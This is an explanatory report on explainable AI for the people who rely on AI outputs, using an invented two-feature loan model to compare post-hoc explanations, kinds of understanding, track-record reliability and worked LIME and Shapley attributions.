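# Explanations of AI outputs for the people who rely on them, and the limits of explaining after the fact

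## The people who rely on AI outputs and the explanations they are given

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. The field exists because people have to act on the outputs of many systems whose calculations no one can follow by reading them. An explanation may be a list of the facts that most affected the output, a coloured patch over part of an image, or a paragraph of prose.

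A loan officer opens an application and sees an AI estimate that the applicant has a 60% risk of not repaying. Such scores are common. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of respondents reported using AI to model credit risk, and according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks are using AI tools to score borrowers and draft loan memos before bankers meet to discuss the request. The officer wants to know whether the score rests on correct and relevant facts. She may know something missing from the data, such as that the missed payment on file was the bank's own mistake, and she will probably have to give a reason if she turns the applicant down.

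A doctor looks at a chest scan on which software has flagged a small shadow as a possible tumour. She needs to know whether the flag reflects signs of disease or something incidental, such as a mark left by the scanner. A mistake could lead to a needless biopsy or an untreated cancer. She can at least examine the shadow herself, so even an explanation that only points to the right spot helps her.

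The third person has asked a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and is reading its answer and the reasons it gives in fluent prose. She has no training in pharmacology. She needs to know whether the answer is correct and where she could check it. She cares how the chatbot arrived at the answer only as far as that helps her judge or check it.

### Users, affected people and developers

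All three are users, meaning people who must decide whether to act on an AI system's output. The loan applicant, by contrast, is an affected person, someone about whom others make a decision using an AI output, and he may never see the score. Developers build the model and look for its faults. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a different purpose for each group. Developers want to improve or debug the model, decision-makers want to trust it to the right degree, and the people it affects want to contest the decision or find out how to get a better one.

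In practice, the person who receives an AI output may not be the one who makes the decision. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system and applies them to several cases. In the loan case, the employee who deals with the customer may only pass on a decision, because more senior staff have already set which scores lead to a refusal. An explanation can hardly improve that employee's judgement if she has no room to use it. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the decision-maker was in the medical case, because a doctor is professionally responsible for the advice but the patient ultimately chooses the treatment.

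The groups also want incompatible things. An applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, but a lender may fear that applicants could use this knowledge to game the system. The fear has some basis, since Lipton (2016) noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and so their credit rating, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, even though they are no more able to repay. Regulators and auditors also want formal documentation, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns may conflict with the simplicity that users want.

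For most of the field's recent history, explanations have gone mainly to developers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Where organisations used explanation methods, the audience was overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists checking a model before release. Loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received explanations less often. Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders. Some explanations took too long to compute, some risked exposing private data, and many clashed with what domain experts believed, in part because models pick up patterns in the data that have no causal basis. An engineer can use such a clash to look for a fault, but a customer would just receive a baffling reason. Most of the organisations already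 using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in the industry, so the sample probably leans towards firms that take openness seriously.

The difference between developers and users also matters when judging explanation methods. A developer who gets a doubtful hint from an explanation can test it by running the model many more times, but a user typically has only one output and little time. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a sharp critique of the field, criticizes explanations offered to users as grounds for trust or as a means of contesting decisions, and sets aside their value for debugging. A method may be useful for debugging a model and still be a poor way to explain a decision to someone at a bank.

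Engineers' guesses are a poor guide to what people affected by AI decisions want to know. For *Information That Matters* (2024), participants with little knowledge of AI asked whatever they liked about an algorithmic decision system and received spoken answers, and the researchers collected the questions. One subject the study covers is intention, meaning what the system is for and what its operators want from it, which can't be found in the model's calculations. Often the answer will come through another person. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a human intermediary who conveys the explanation to those affected, as a loan officer might to an applicant. The intermediary has to understand the explanation well enough to pass it on. In some places, the law sets a minimum for what people must be told. From January 2027, banks in Colorado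 will have to show customers the data that AI used to deny them a loan, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

### A loan model small enough to print

In this report, a model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. A computer usually works out this procedure from past cases, instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Each fact that goes in is called an input feature. A lending model might use a borrower's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance of default, meaning failure to repay.

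Here is an invented model with only two features: whether the applicant has a low income and whether the applicant has missed a payment.

| Low income | Missed payment | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

The bank refuses every loan with an estimated risk above 40%. Ana has a low income and has missed a payment. Her estimated risk is 60%, so the bank refuses her loan.

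Even in this model, it isn't obvious how much of Ana's risk is due to her income. Starting from 10%, low income alone adds 10 percentage points and a missed payment alone adds 20, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points arise only when both facts are present, so there is no obvious way to divide them between the two.

Anyone who has the table can follow the whole calculation. This makes the table an interpretable model, meaning that the calculation itself can serve as the explanation of any output. Such a table becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who mentioned having 60 features. If each were a simple yes or no, the table would need 2<sup>60</sup> rows, more than a billion billion. Modern models instead compute the output from thousands, millions or billions of learned numbers, few of which mean anything to a reader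 on their own. A model whose calculation people cannot understand is called a black box.

Complexity is only one reason Ana might lack a satisfactory explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the explainability programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, lists four problems identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten. A company may keep an algorithm secret. The algorithm may be too complex for a layperson to understand. It may use relevant information and still reach unreasonable or discriminatory decisions. And people may understand how it works but want to know how it fits with law or morality. If the bank gave Ana the table, that would remove the secrecy, and the table is not complex. She could still object that, among people who missed a payment, it is unjust to double the estimated risk of some merely because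 they are poor.

The usual remedy for a black box, a model nobody can read directly, is a post-hoc explanation, which a further step produces to account for an output. Lipton observed that this lets developers keep an accurate but opaque model and interpret it afterwards. However, the explanation is then separate from the calculation that produced the output. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that such explanations approximate what a system outputs but do not describe how it reasons, because a separate mechanism constructs them after the fact. This objection applies to a large and popular group of post-hoc techniques, but not to all of them, since some do draw on a model's internal calculations. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that an end user may find it impossible to tell a rationalisation from an explanation that reports the actual decision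 process.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one output, such as Ana's 60%. A global explanation concerns the whole model, as the four-row table does for the loan model. Confusing the two leads to errors. Ana's low income raised her risk by 30 points, since an applicant with a missed payment and a higher income would have scored 30% instead of 60%. If the loan officer applies that figure to the next applicant, who has a low income and a clean payment record, she will overestimate the effect by a factor of three, because low income adds only 10 points to his risk. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies this kind of error, in which users draw conclusions that the explanation does not justify. Users nearly always get local explanations. None of the people whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying a global explanation, though some had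 studied the techniques in research.

### From printed rules to prose

The first AI systems that explained themselves printed their own rules. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists), to advise doctors on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program lists what it has already established about the organism, then prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW traces any established fact back to the rule that produced it, or to the doctor's own earlier reply. The feature began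 as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in code, before the team saw that an English version would be useful to physicians. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that a later survey of 200 physicians found good explanations to be the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

Neural networks had no such rules to print. A network learns by adjusting many numbers until its outputs fit the training cases, and the result is a black box even to the people who trained it. Mueller and colleagues wrote that managers could understand a simple statistical model and defend its results to shareholders and regulators, but could no longer do so with deep networks. Researchers responded in the mid-2010s with a wave of post-hoc methods. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) singles out LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, SHAP,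 which borrows from game theory, and the counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. LIME and SHAP are both forms of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution. Language models then made explanation look effortless, because a user can ask one for its reasons and get back a paragraph, called a self-explanation. Lipton described a forerunner of this idea, a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, put the strategy into words. He warned that those words might not describe the first model's decisions faithfully, however plausible they seemed.

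### Two questions to keep apart

MYCIN explained its conclusions by printing the rules it had applied, so its explanations were almost guaranteed to be accurate. But *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes that the rules did not include the reasons their conclusions followed from their conditions, a serious gap for a student who did not already know the medicine. An accurate explanation can be even less useful than this. In the limiting case, *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* remarks, one could dump the contents of a computer's memory at every instruction. The record would be complete, but it would not help a loan officer understand the output.

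Now suppose the bank writes to Ana that it refused her because she has moved house too often. The letter is clear and she finds it believable, so she decides to stay where she is. But the model has no feature for changes of address, so the estimate would still be 60% even if she stayed for ten years.

Some explanations also help users without describing the model's calculation. Lipton's example is a diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past cases, which may inform her judgement without showing how the model works. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and proposes that explanations for users should answer "Why does this make sense?", leaving "How did the algorithm decide?" to developers, auditors and experts who validate the model. Answering the first question is a reasonable way to help a doctor, but it becomes dangerous when she mistakes the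 answer for an account of how the model decided, because a fluent writer, human or machine, can also make a wrong diagnosis seem sensible.

Any explanation should be checked for whether it is true of the model and whether it helps the person decide. Only experiments on the model can settle the first question. To answer the second, researchers have to watch what people do, for example whether a doctor acts on the model's correct flags and dismisses the false ones.

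## What it means to understand why a system gave an output

When Ana's loan officer asks why the model put the risk at 60%, she may want any of four things: to know what in the model led to the number, to be able to predict what the model will do with the next application, to know why Ana got this score when somebody else got a lower one, or to have reasons to believe the score. People use the word "understanding" for all four, and arguments about AI explanations often shift from one to another. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warned that methods for explaining a decision have no well-defined goal until someone settles what it means to understand a decision.

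### Four kinds of understanding

Causal understanding means knowing what in the model made it produce the output. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) adopts a standard test for causes, which is to change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the result changes. Either a higher income or a clean payment record would have brought Ana under the bank's limit, so her income and her payment record are both causes of the refusal, and neither would have caused it alone.

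Predictive understanding is the ability to say what the model would output for other, similar applications. Simulatability is how well an explanation gives people this ability. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding by what a person can do, which has the advantage of being testable. But a person can predict a model well while being wrong about its causes. Suppose nearly everyone in town with both a low income and a missed payment rents their home, and few other applicants do. An officer who has noticed that renters get refused will predict most decisions correctly. But the model has no feature for housing, so buying a house would not change Ana's score.

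Contrastive understanding is knowing why the system gave this output rather than a particular alternative. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that when people ask why something happened, they generally mean why it happened instead of something else, usually something they had expected. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

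Ana's question changes with its foil in the same way. If she is comparing herself with her sister, who got a loan and also has a low income but has never missed a payment, the answer is the missed payment. If she is comparing herself with a colleague who missed a payment but earns more, the answer is her income. A full list of what went into the score would contain both answers, and she would have to pick out the one she wanted. For this reason, Miller denies that showing a layperson a chain of causes amounts to an explanation.

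A contrastive answer can also be much shorter than a complete one. If a program labels a picture as a beetle and someone asks why not a spider, the answer can mention the six legs and leave out the eyes and wings. But people usually don't state the foil. Interpreting "why was I refused?" as "why was I refused instead of anything else?" would again require the full list of causes, so the system has to ask for the foil or guess it.

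Some philosophers doubt that all explanations are contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions, especially those people ask out of curiosity, have no implied foil and call for a full causal explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for them even if they were. The dispute matters less for Ana, because she already has a foil in mind, which is the better decision she hoped for.

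Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which explore small changes to the input. The distinction is clearer when a system chooses among many labels than when it chooses between two, as with the bank's yes or no. Asking why the bank refused Ana rather than approving her is close to asking what would have had to be different for it to approve her.

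The last kind of understanding is having reasons to think that the output is correct. Miller calls an account that gives such reasons a justification, and notes that it need not describe how the system reached its decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people should want justification from algorithms. In their view, understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions than seeing how the algorithm works. Researchers who promise "explanations" usually do not mean reasons of this kind. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, complains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the term is misleading because it refers to understanding how a model works, not how the world works.

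### A true account of a wrong score, and a false account of a right one

A 60% estimate of Ana's default risk is correct if 60% of people in her actual circumstances default, even if she repays her loan.

Suppose the missed payment on Ana's file was the bank's own mistake. Her score should have been 20%, and she should have got the loan. The officer reads that the model gave 60% because the file shows a low income and a missed payment. This explanation is true, and the officer now knows what caused the score and why Ana did worse than her sister. If the officer has the whole table, she can also predict any other applicant's score. But none of this gives her a reason to think Ana's score is right, and if the explanation makes her more confident in it, she is worse off than before she read it.

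This explanation mentions the payment, so she might look it up and find the mistake. It would not help her find a fault in the model itself. Suppose the bank built its table from loans it made during a recession, and in normal times only 35% of borrowers with a low income and a missed payment default. The officer could not discover this by studying the table. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) argues more generally that understanding a model's behaviour may not be enough to judge whether the model is wrong or has learned too little for the task.

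Suppose instead that the file is accurate and that 60 in every 100 such applicants do default, but the officer gets the false explanation from the bank's letter, that Ana has moved house too often. If the bank has checked its model against thousands of past loans, the officer has a good reason to accept the score that doesn't depend on the explanation. But she will still mispredict the score of the next applicant who has moved often, and she can't give Ana useful advice. She also fails Ana morally if, as Fleisher argues, a person who is denied a loan is owed the real reasons for the decision.

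Knowing how a model produced an output is different from having reason to believe it, and a user can have either without the other.

### The argument for explaining outputs

The usual case for giving users explanations has three premises:

1. A user who relies on an output responsibly has reason to think that this output is right.
2. She can have that reason only if she understands why the system produced the output.
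3. Explanations supply that understanding.

If all three are true, explanations meet a need that users cannot responsibly ignore. Few people dispute that users need a reason to rely on a system responsibly. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* notes that people accountable for a computational system cannot simply assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

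The second premise, which links having a reason to understanding the output, is far more doubtful. Ana's case shows that causal understanding differs from justification. The premise could still be true, but only if understanding how the model works were the only way to have a reason to believe its output.

### Whether a tested record is enough

The obvious alternative is a record of testing. If an espresso machine has made good coffee every morning for years, its owner has reason to expect a good cup tomorrow, even if she doesn't know how the machine works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, borrow this example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman to defend computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Many computations have more steps than anyone could check in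 a lifetime. If someone had to check the steps before a result could be believed, scientists would not be justified in believing most of what their computers produce.

The evidence for this has to come from outside the calculation, and they describe four sources of it. The first is verification and validation: checking that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and comparing its results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives when researchers build the model in different ways. The other two are the history of successes and failures with such programs and the judgement of experts, which they consider rather weak on its own. Goldman required only that the process be reliable, but they also require a researcher who trusts a test to be able to give reasons for trusting it.

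They had computer simulations in mind, which often start from well-established physical theory. A loan model has no such theory behind it, so evidence of its reliability has to come mostly from comparing its outputs with real outcomes. Durán has since extended the view to algorithms more widely in *Beyond Transparency*. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, where they imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff may trust its doses if the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculation.

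Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations move opacity rather than remove it, because a post-hoc explanation comes from a second algorithm, which the user then needs a reason to trust. But the second algorithm need not be opaque. If it is a model with five terms, anyone can work through it by hand. The user still needs evidence that it matches the first model, and researchers can test that by measuring faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what made the model produce the output. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency among the things that help establish an algorithm's reliability.

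Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades while its mechanism remained uncertain. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to gentler operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, and a series of clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. About half of the drugs that enter the final phase of clinical trials fail there, even though researchers had a theory of why they should work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because its reasoning is easier to follow, it will miss some diagnoses that the more accurate system would have caught. The medical precedent supports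 trust in AI systems only if they are tested as rigorously as drugs.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a "black box problem". She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, and that people treat a lack of interpretability as the problem itself, though interpretability is only one possible solution to problems such as unfairness. To check whether its model treats poor applicants unfairly, for example, a bank can compare the model's scores with actual repayments in each income group, without looking inside the model.

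Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in health care, thinks explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks. She and her colleagues think current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients.

However, a system's record is evidence of how it will perform only if future cases resemble past ones. An image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs may learn to label everything orange as a basketball. It could then pass every test that uses pictures from the same collection but mislabel traffic cones. Reliability can also differ between institutions. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that the cancer-treatment system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable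 at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity in medical AI as a problem partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond its training data.

More testing is often the remedy, as a defender of records can argue, but a bank may need years to find out which of its loans were good. In the meantime, an explanation could show that the model depends on a factor that no longer matters.

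A system's record of accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show which outputs are wrong. A face-recognition system may nearly always pick out the right suspect, but when it picks out an innocent person, the police cannot tell from the record that this case is an error. Systems can partly address this by reporting how likely each output is to be correct. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* gives the example of two scans that software would both classify as healthy, one with a 0.1% chance of disease and the other with a 30% chance. A doctor would probably treat the two patients differently. But it is hard to keep such probabilities reliable once conditions change, and they cover only what the model was given. Among the applicants who score 60%, a few have mistakes in their files, and the bank's record of accuracy doesn't identify Ana as one of them. An explanation that mentions the missed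 payment gives the officer something to check. A copy of the file would work just as well if the model used only two features, but if it used sixty, the explanation helps the officer know where to look first.

A system's track record also does not settle who is answerable for a decision. Durán and Jongsma agree, arguing that reliability justifies a doctor in believing an output but not yet in acting on it. Their example is software that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first. An explanation of the prediction would not settle whether to treat or wait either. Similarly, explaining how the model arrived at 60% does not explain why the bank refuses everyone above 40%. Whoever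 at the bank chose that limit ought to defend it.

Durán and Jongsma think a doctor can be responsible for using a system that she cannot explain, as she already is when she uses an MRI scanner. This is plausible as long as she is free to disagree with the system, but much less so for a bank employee who only passes on its decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, makes a similar distinction. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

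The second premise is therefore too strong. A user can have good reason to believe an output that she doesn't understand. Understanding is more valuable when the record is limited, or when the user has information about the case that the model lacks.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Another objection to the second premise is that nobody applies it to people. Durán and Jongsma report that John Zerilli and colleagues reject the common assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect a human decision. If a human underwriter had refused Ana's loan, he would have given her a reason, but she could not have checked whether it was his real reason. He might not have known himself. If we accept after-the-fact reasons from him, it seems unfair to reject them from a machine.

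This complaint is fair against anyone who insists on a complete account of a neural network's calculation, since no underwriter could give one for his own brain. It is weaker against people who want reasons that someone will stand by. When the underwriter says he refused Ana because of a missed payment, he commits himself to that reason. If he then lends to a man with the same income and record, she can point out the inconsistency, and his manager can hold him to account. Nobody is committed to an automatically generated explanation unless the bank chooses to stand behind it.

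There are also reasons to ask more of a model than of a person. The underwriter's blind spots affect only the applicants he sees, and they can try another branch. If the whole bank uses a faulty model, the fault affects every applicant with the same facts, so trying another branch would not help. People also have long experience with the mistakes that tired or prejudiced colleagues make, but very little with classifiers that mistake traffic cones for basketballs.

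The bank can also get more evidence from a model than from an underwriter. It can rerun Ana's application with a higher income and see exactly how the score changes, which nobody can do with an underwriter's judgement. Asking for better evidence where it is easy to get does not seem like a double standard. If it is one, the bank could also respond by checking its underwriters more carefully.

### Whether explanations supply understanding

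Explanations may make people feel they understand without giving them the understanding that the third premise assumes. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how they worked, step by step. People lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand how things work in far more detail than they do, and tend to find out only when they have to explain something themselves.

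An officer who reads two short reasons for Ana's score could easily fall for this illusion, because the reasons are easy to follow and nobody asks her to do anything with them. This can happen even when the explanation is true. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, worry about false explanations. They argue that post-hoc explanations may have no causal connection with the predictions they are supposed to explain, and they call what users get from them "ersatz understanding". Miller points out that the explainer may want to create trust while the listener wants to understand, and that a less accurate but more convincing explanation can be better for creating trust.

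One defence is to make understanding depend on ability. Fleisher adopts an account on which a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the causal information in it. The officer could ask herself what Ana's score would have been with a higher income. If she can't work out that the answer is 30%, she feels that she understands the score but doesn't.

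That test is no help if the explanation misdescribes the model, as many do to some degree. The simple model that LIME fits around a case works differently from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. Critics conclude that it provides a rationalisation and little real understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because scientists often learn from inaccurate models. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but the law is still roughly accurate in a wide range of conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better. Leaving out the attractions makes the law simple enough to use and indicates that they hardly matter in those conditions. Fleisher argues that LIME's simplifications bring the same benefits.

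For example, someone might give the officer a simplified explanation of Ana's score: start from 60%, subtract 30 points for a higher income, and subtract 40 points for a clean payment record. This gives the correct output for Ana's sister (20%) and her colleague (30%). But for an applicant with both a higher income and a clean record, it gives minus 10%, while the model's output is 10%. The explanation wrongly treats the two facts as if they acted separately, but it is accurate for Ana and for anyone who differs from her in only one respect.

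The comparison with the gas law is weakest here, because physicists know the conditions in which the law breaks down, whereas a user who receives an explanation of one output usually does not know how far it applies. Most errors will also be harder to spot than a negative probability. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter noticed the same resemblance to scientific models, and Fleisher reports that they took it as a reason to doubt most post-hoc methods. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, sides with Fleisher, arguing that the field is broadly right to prioritise explanations people can follow over complete ones. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, addresses the remaining problem of how to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

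Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle. He concedes that different methods often pick out different features as the most important for the same output, that an adversary can manipulate some of these methods, and that successful uses may be rare at present. A user who has only one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the successes.

Even a perfect grasp of the model might leave the officer knowing little about why people default. Sullivan (2022) argues in an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, that the understanding people can get from a model is not limited by its complexity or by its being a black box. Instead, they often lack evidence linking the model to the thing in the world that it is about. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, summarises the view as saying that a model can offer only an account of how something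 might happen until scientists have reduced their uncertainty about this link. Jensen questions whether the missing link is as great an obstacle as Sullivan thinks.

The gap is serious for the loan officer, at least. She can see the whole four-row table, but it contains no evidence that people with a low income and a missed payment really default 60% of the time, let alone that a low income is part of the reason. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model could not add that evidence. The bank would have to find out what happened to the people it lent to.

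## Explanations that score each input

A feature attribution for Ana's 60% risk gives one score to her low income and another to her missed payment. Because 20 points of that risk arise only when both facts are present, scoring them separately requires a rule for dividing those points. The popular methods use different rules, so they can give Ana different scores without any of them being wrong.

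### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only the model's outputs and never looks inside it. "Local" refers to the hope that even a very complicated model behaves simply near any one case. LIME works in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a picture.
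2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
4. Find the weighted sum of the inputs that best reproduces the recorded outputs, using only a few inputs so that a person can read the result.
5. Report the coefficients of that sum as the scores.

Ana's case has only four possible applications, so LIME can try them all. If it counts them equally, the best fit starts at 5%, adds 20 points for a low income and adds 30 for a missed payment. This gives 5%, 25%, 35% and 55% for the four rows of the table, where the model gives 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Each estimate is off by 5 points, and no other pair of scores would fit the four rows better.

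If LIME ignores the applicant with neither problem, who is the least like Ana, and fits only Ana and her two nearest neighbours, the scores rise to 30 and 40. The officer's simplified explanation earlier used these same figures. It was exact for these three applicants but gave minus 10% for the fourth.

LIME's usual weights fall between these extremes. If each neighbour counts half as much as Ana and the fourth applicant counts a quarter as much, the scores are about 23 and 33. The scores depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which somebody has to choose. With more features, LIME must use a random sample of the possible copies, so its scores also vary with the sample, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns.

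LIME can attribute a prediction only to the parts of the input that it varies. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint. Greying out patches of a photograph would not reveal this, because the tint covers the whole image.

In an early test of LIME, its developers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to go by the background. The developers showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw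 the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow or background.

That is a large change, but some of it may have come from looking at the pictures a second time, since no comparison group looked twice without explanations. The students were also doing a developer's job, finding a fault in a model by looking at several outputs, whereas a doctor with one flagged scan has much less evidence.

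### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the input features as the players and the output as the payoff. They start from a reference case, switch its features one at a time to the values in the case being explained, and record how much the output changes at each step. These changes depend on the order, so researchers average each feature's change over every possible order.

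Take an applicant with neither problem as the reference for Ana:

| Order | Points from low income | Points from missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low income first | 10 | 40 |
| Missed payment first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The two averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 50, exactly the gap between 10% and 60%.

For a model with n features, the score of feature i is:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

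The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have Ana's values and the others have the reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i also takes Ana's value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both shares are one half, and the score for Ana's income is ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20.

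*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used this idea to develop SHAP, or Shapley Additive Explanations. Others had already applied Shapley values to models, but the paper showed how several existing methods were related and proposed faster ways to estimate the scores. Speed matters because the number of sets S doubles with each added feature, so the software usually has to sample them unless it can exploit the model's structure.

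They also showed that a LIME-style fit returns Shapley values if it uses the right weights, which force it to match the model exactly at the reference case and the case at hand. For Ana, the fit must start at 10% and end at 60%. Its scores are again 20 and 30, but it overestimates the risk of each applicant in between by 10 points. LIME's equal-weight fit happened to give the same scores because there are only two features.

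Shapley values are attractive mainly because they are provably the only way of dividing a payoff that meets a short list of conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never changes the payoff. However, the proof assumes the game is already defined, and somebody still has to choose the reference.

### What the case is compared with

Suppose the reference is Ana's sister, who has a low income but has never missed a payment. Her risk is 20%. Switching her income to Ana's changes nothing, because both incomes are low, so income now scores 0. The missed payment scores 40 whichever input is switched first.

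Both pairs of scores are correct. The first pair divides up the difference between Ana and an applicant with neither problem, and the second does the same for Ana and her sister. As in Miller's point about foils, the right comparison depends on which alternative the person has in mind. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore argue that people should choose the reference deliberately instead of leaving it hidden in the software.

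The software often compares a case with a collection of other cases. Merrick and Taly proved that, for a common way of doing this, an input's score is the average of its scores against each case in the collection. If the bank compares Ana with its approved applicants, and the three approved groups are equally common, her income scores about 17 and her missed payment about 23. These add up to the 40-point difference between her risk and the average approved applicant's.

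The choice of comparison group can change what a loan officer would conclude. Merrick and Taly trained a model on data from Lending Club, an online lender, and explained why it would reject one high-income borrower. The model estimated his risk of default at 0.28. When he was compared with all applicants, his credit score, income and debt ratio were each given a score of 0.00, as if they had played no part. When he was compared with accepted applicants only, the scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, which together made up about 30% of the gap between his estimated risk and the average for that group.

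An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. In a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the time of day had a score of only about 3 rentals for a prediction of 210. Yet it was the most influential feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others. When Merrick and Taly used a random sample of 100 comparison cases instead of the full set, the score was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. A user who saw only the −10 could not tell how uncertain it was.

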